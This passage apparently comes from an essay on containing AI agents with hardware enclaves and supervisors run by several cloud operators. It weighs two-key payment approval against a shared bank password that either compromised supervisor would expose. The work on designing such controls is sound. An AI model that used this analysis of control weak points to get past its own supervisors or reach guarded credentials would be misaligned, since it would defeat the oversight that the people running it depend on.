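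One reader of the engineer's article asked whether the advice meant trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon after all. The engineer replied that today's enclaves can't be trusted when an attacker has physical control of the server, so someone has to guard it. That is a serious limitation for a customer who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting a cloud company. It matters much less when the purpose is to contain an agent, because the agent is then the adversary and the cloud company has good reason to keep it away from the hardware.

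Using several operators strengthens some guarantees and weakens others. If two companies each run a supervisor and a payment needs approval from both, a forger has to compromise both supervisors, much like Saltzer and Schroeder's vault with two keys. But if each supervisor holds the bank password, an attacker can steal it by compromising either one.
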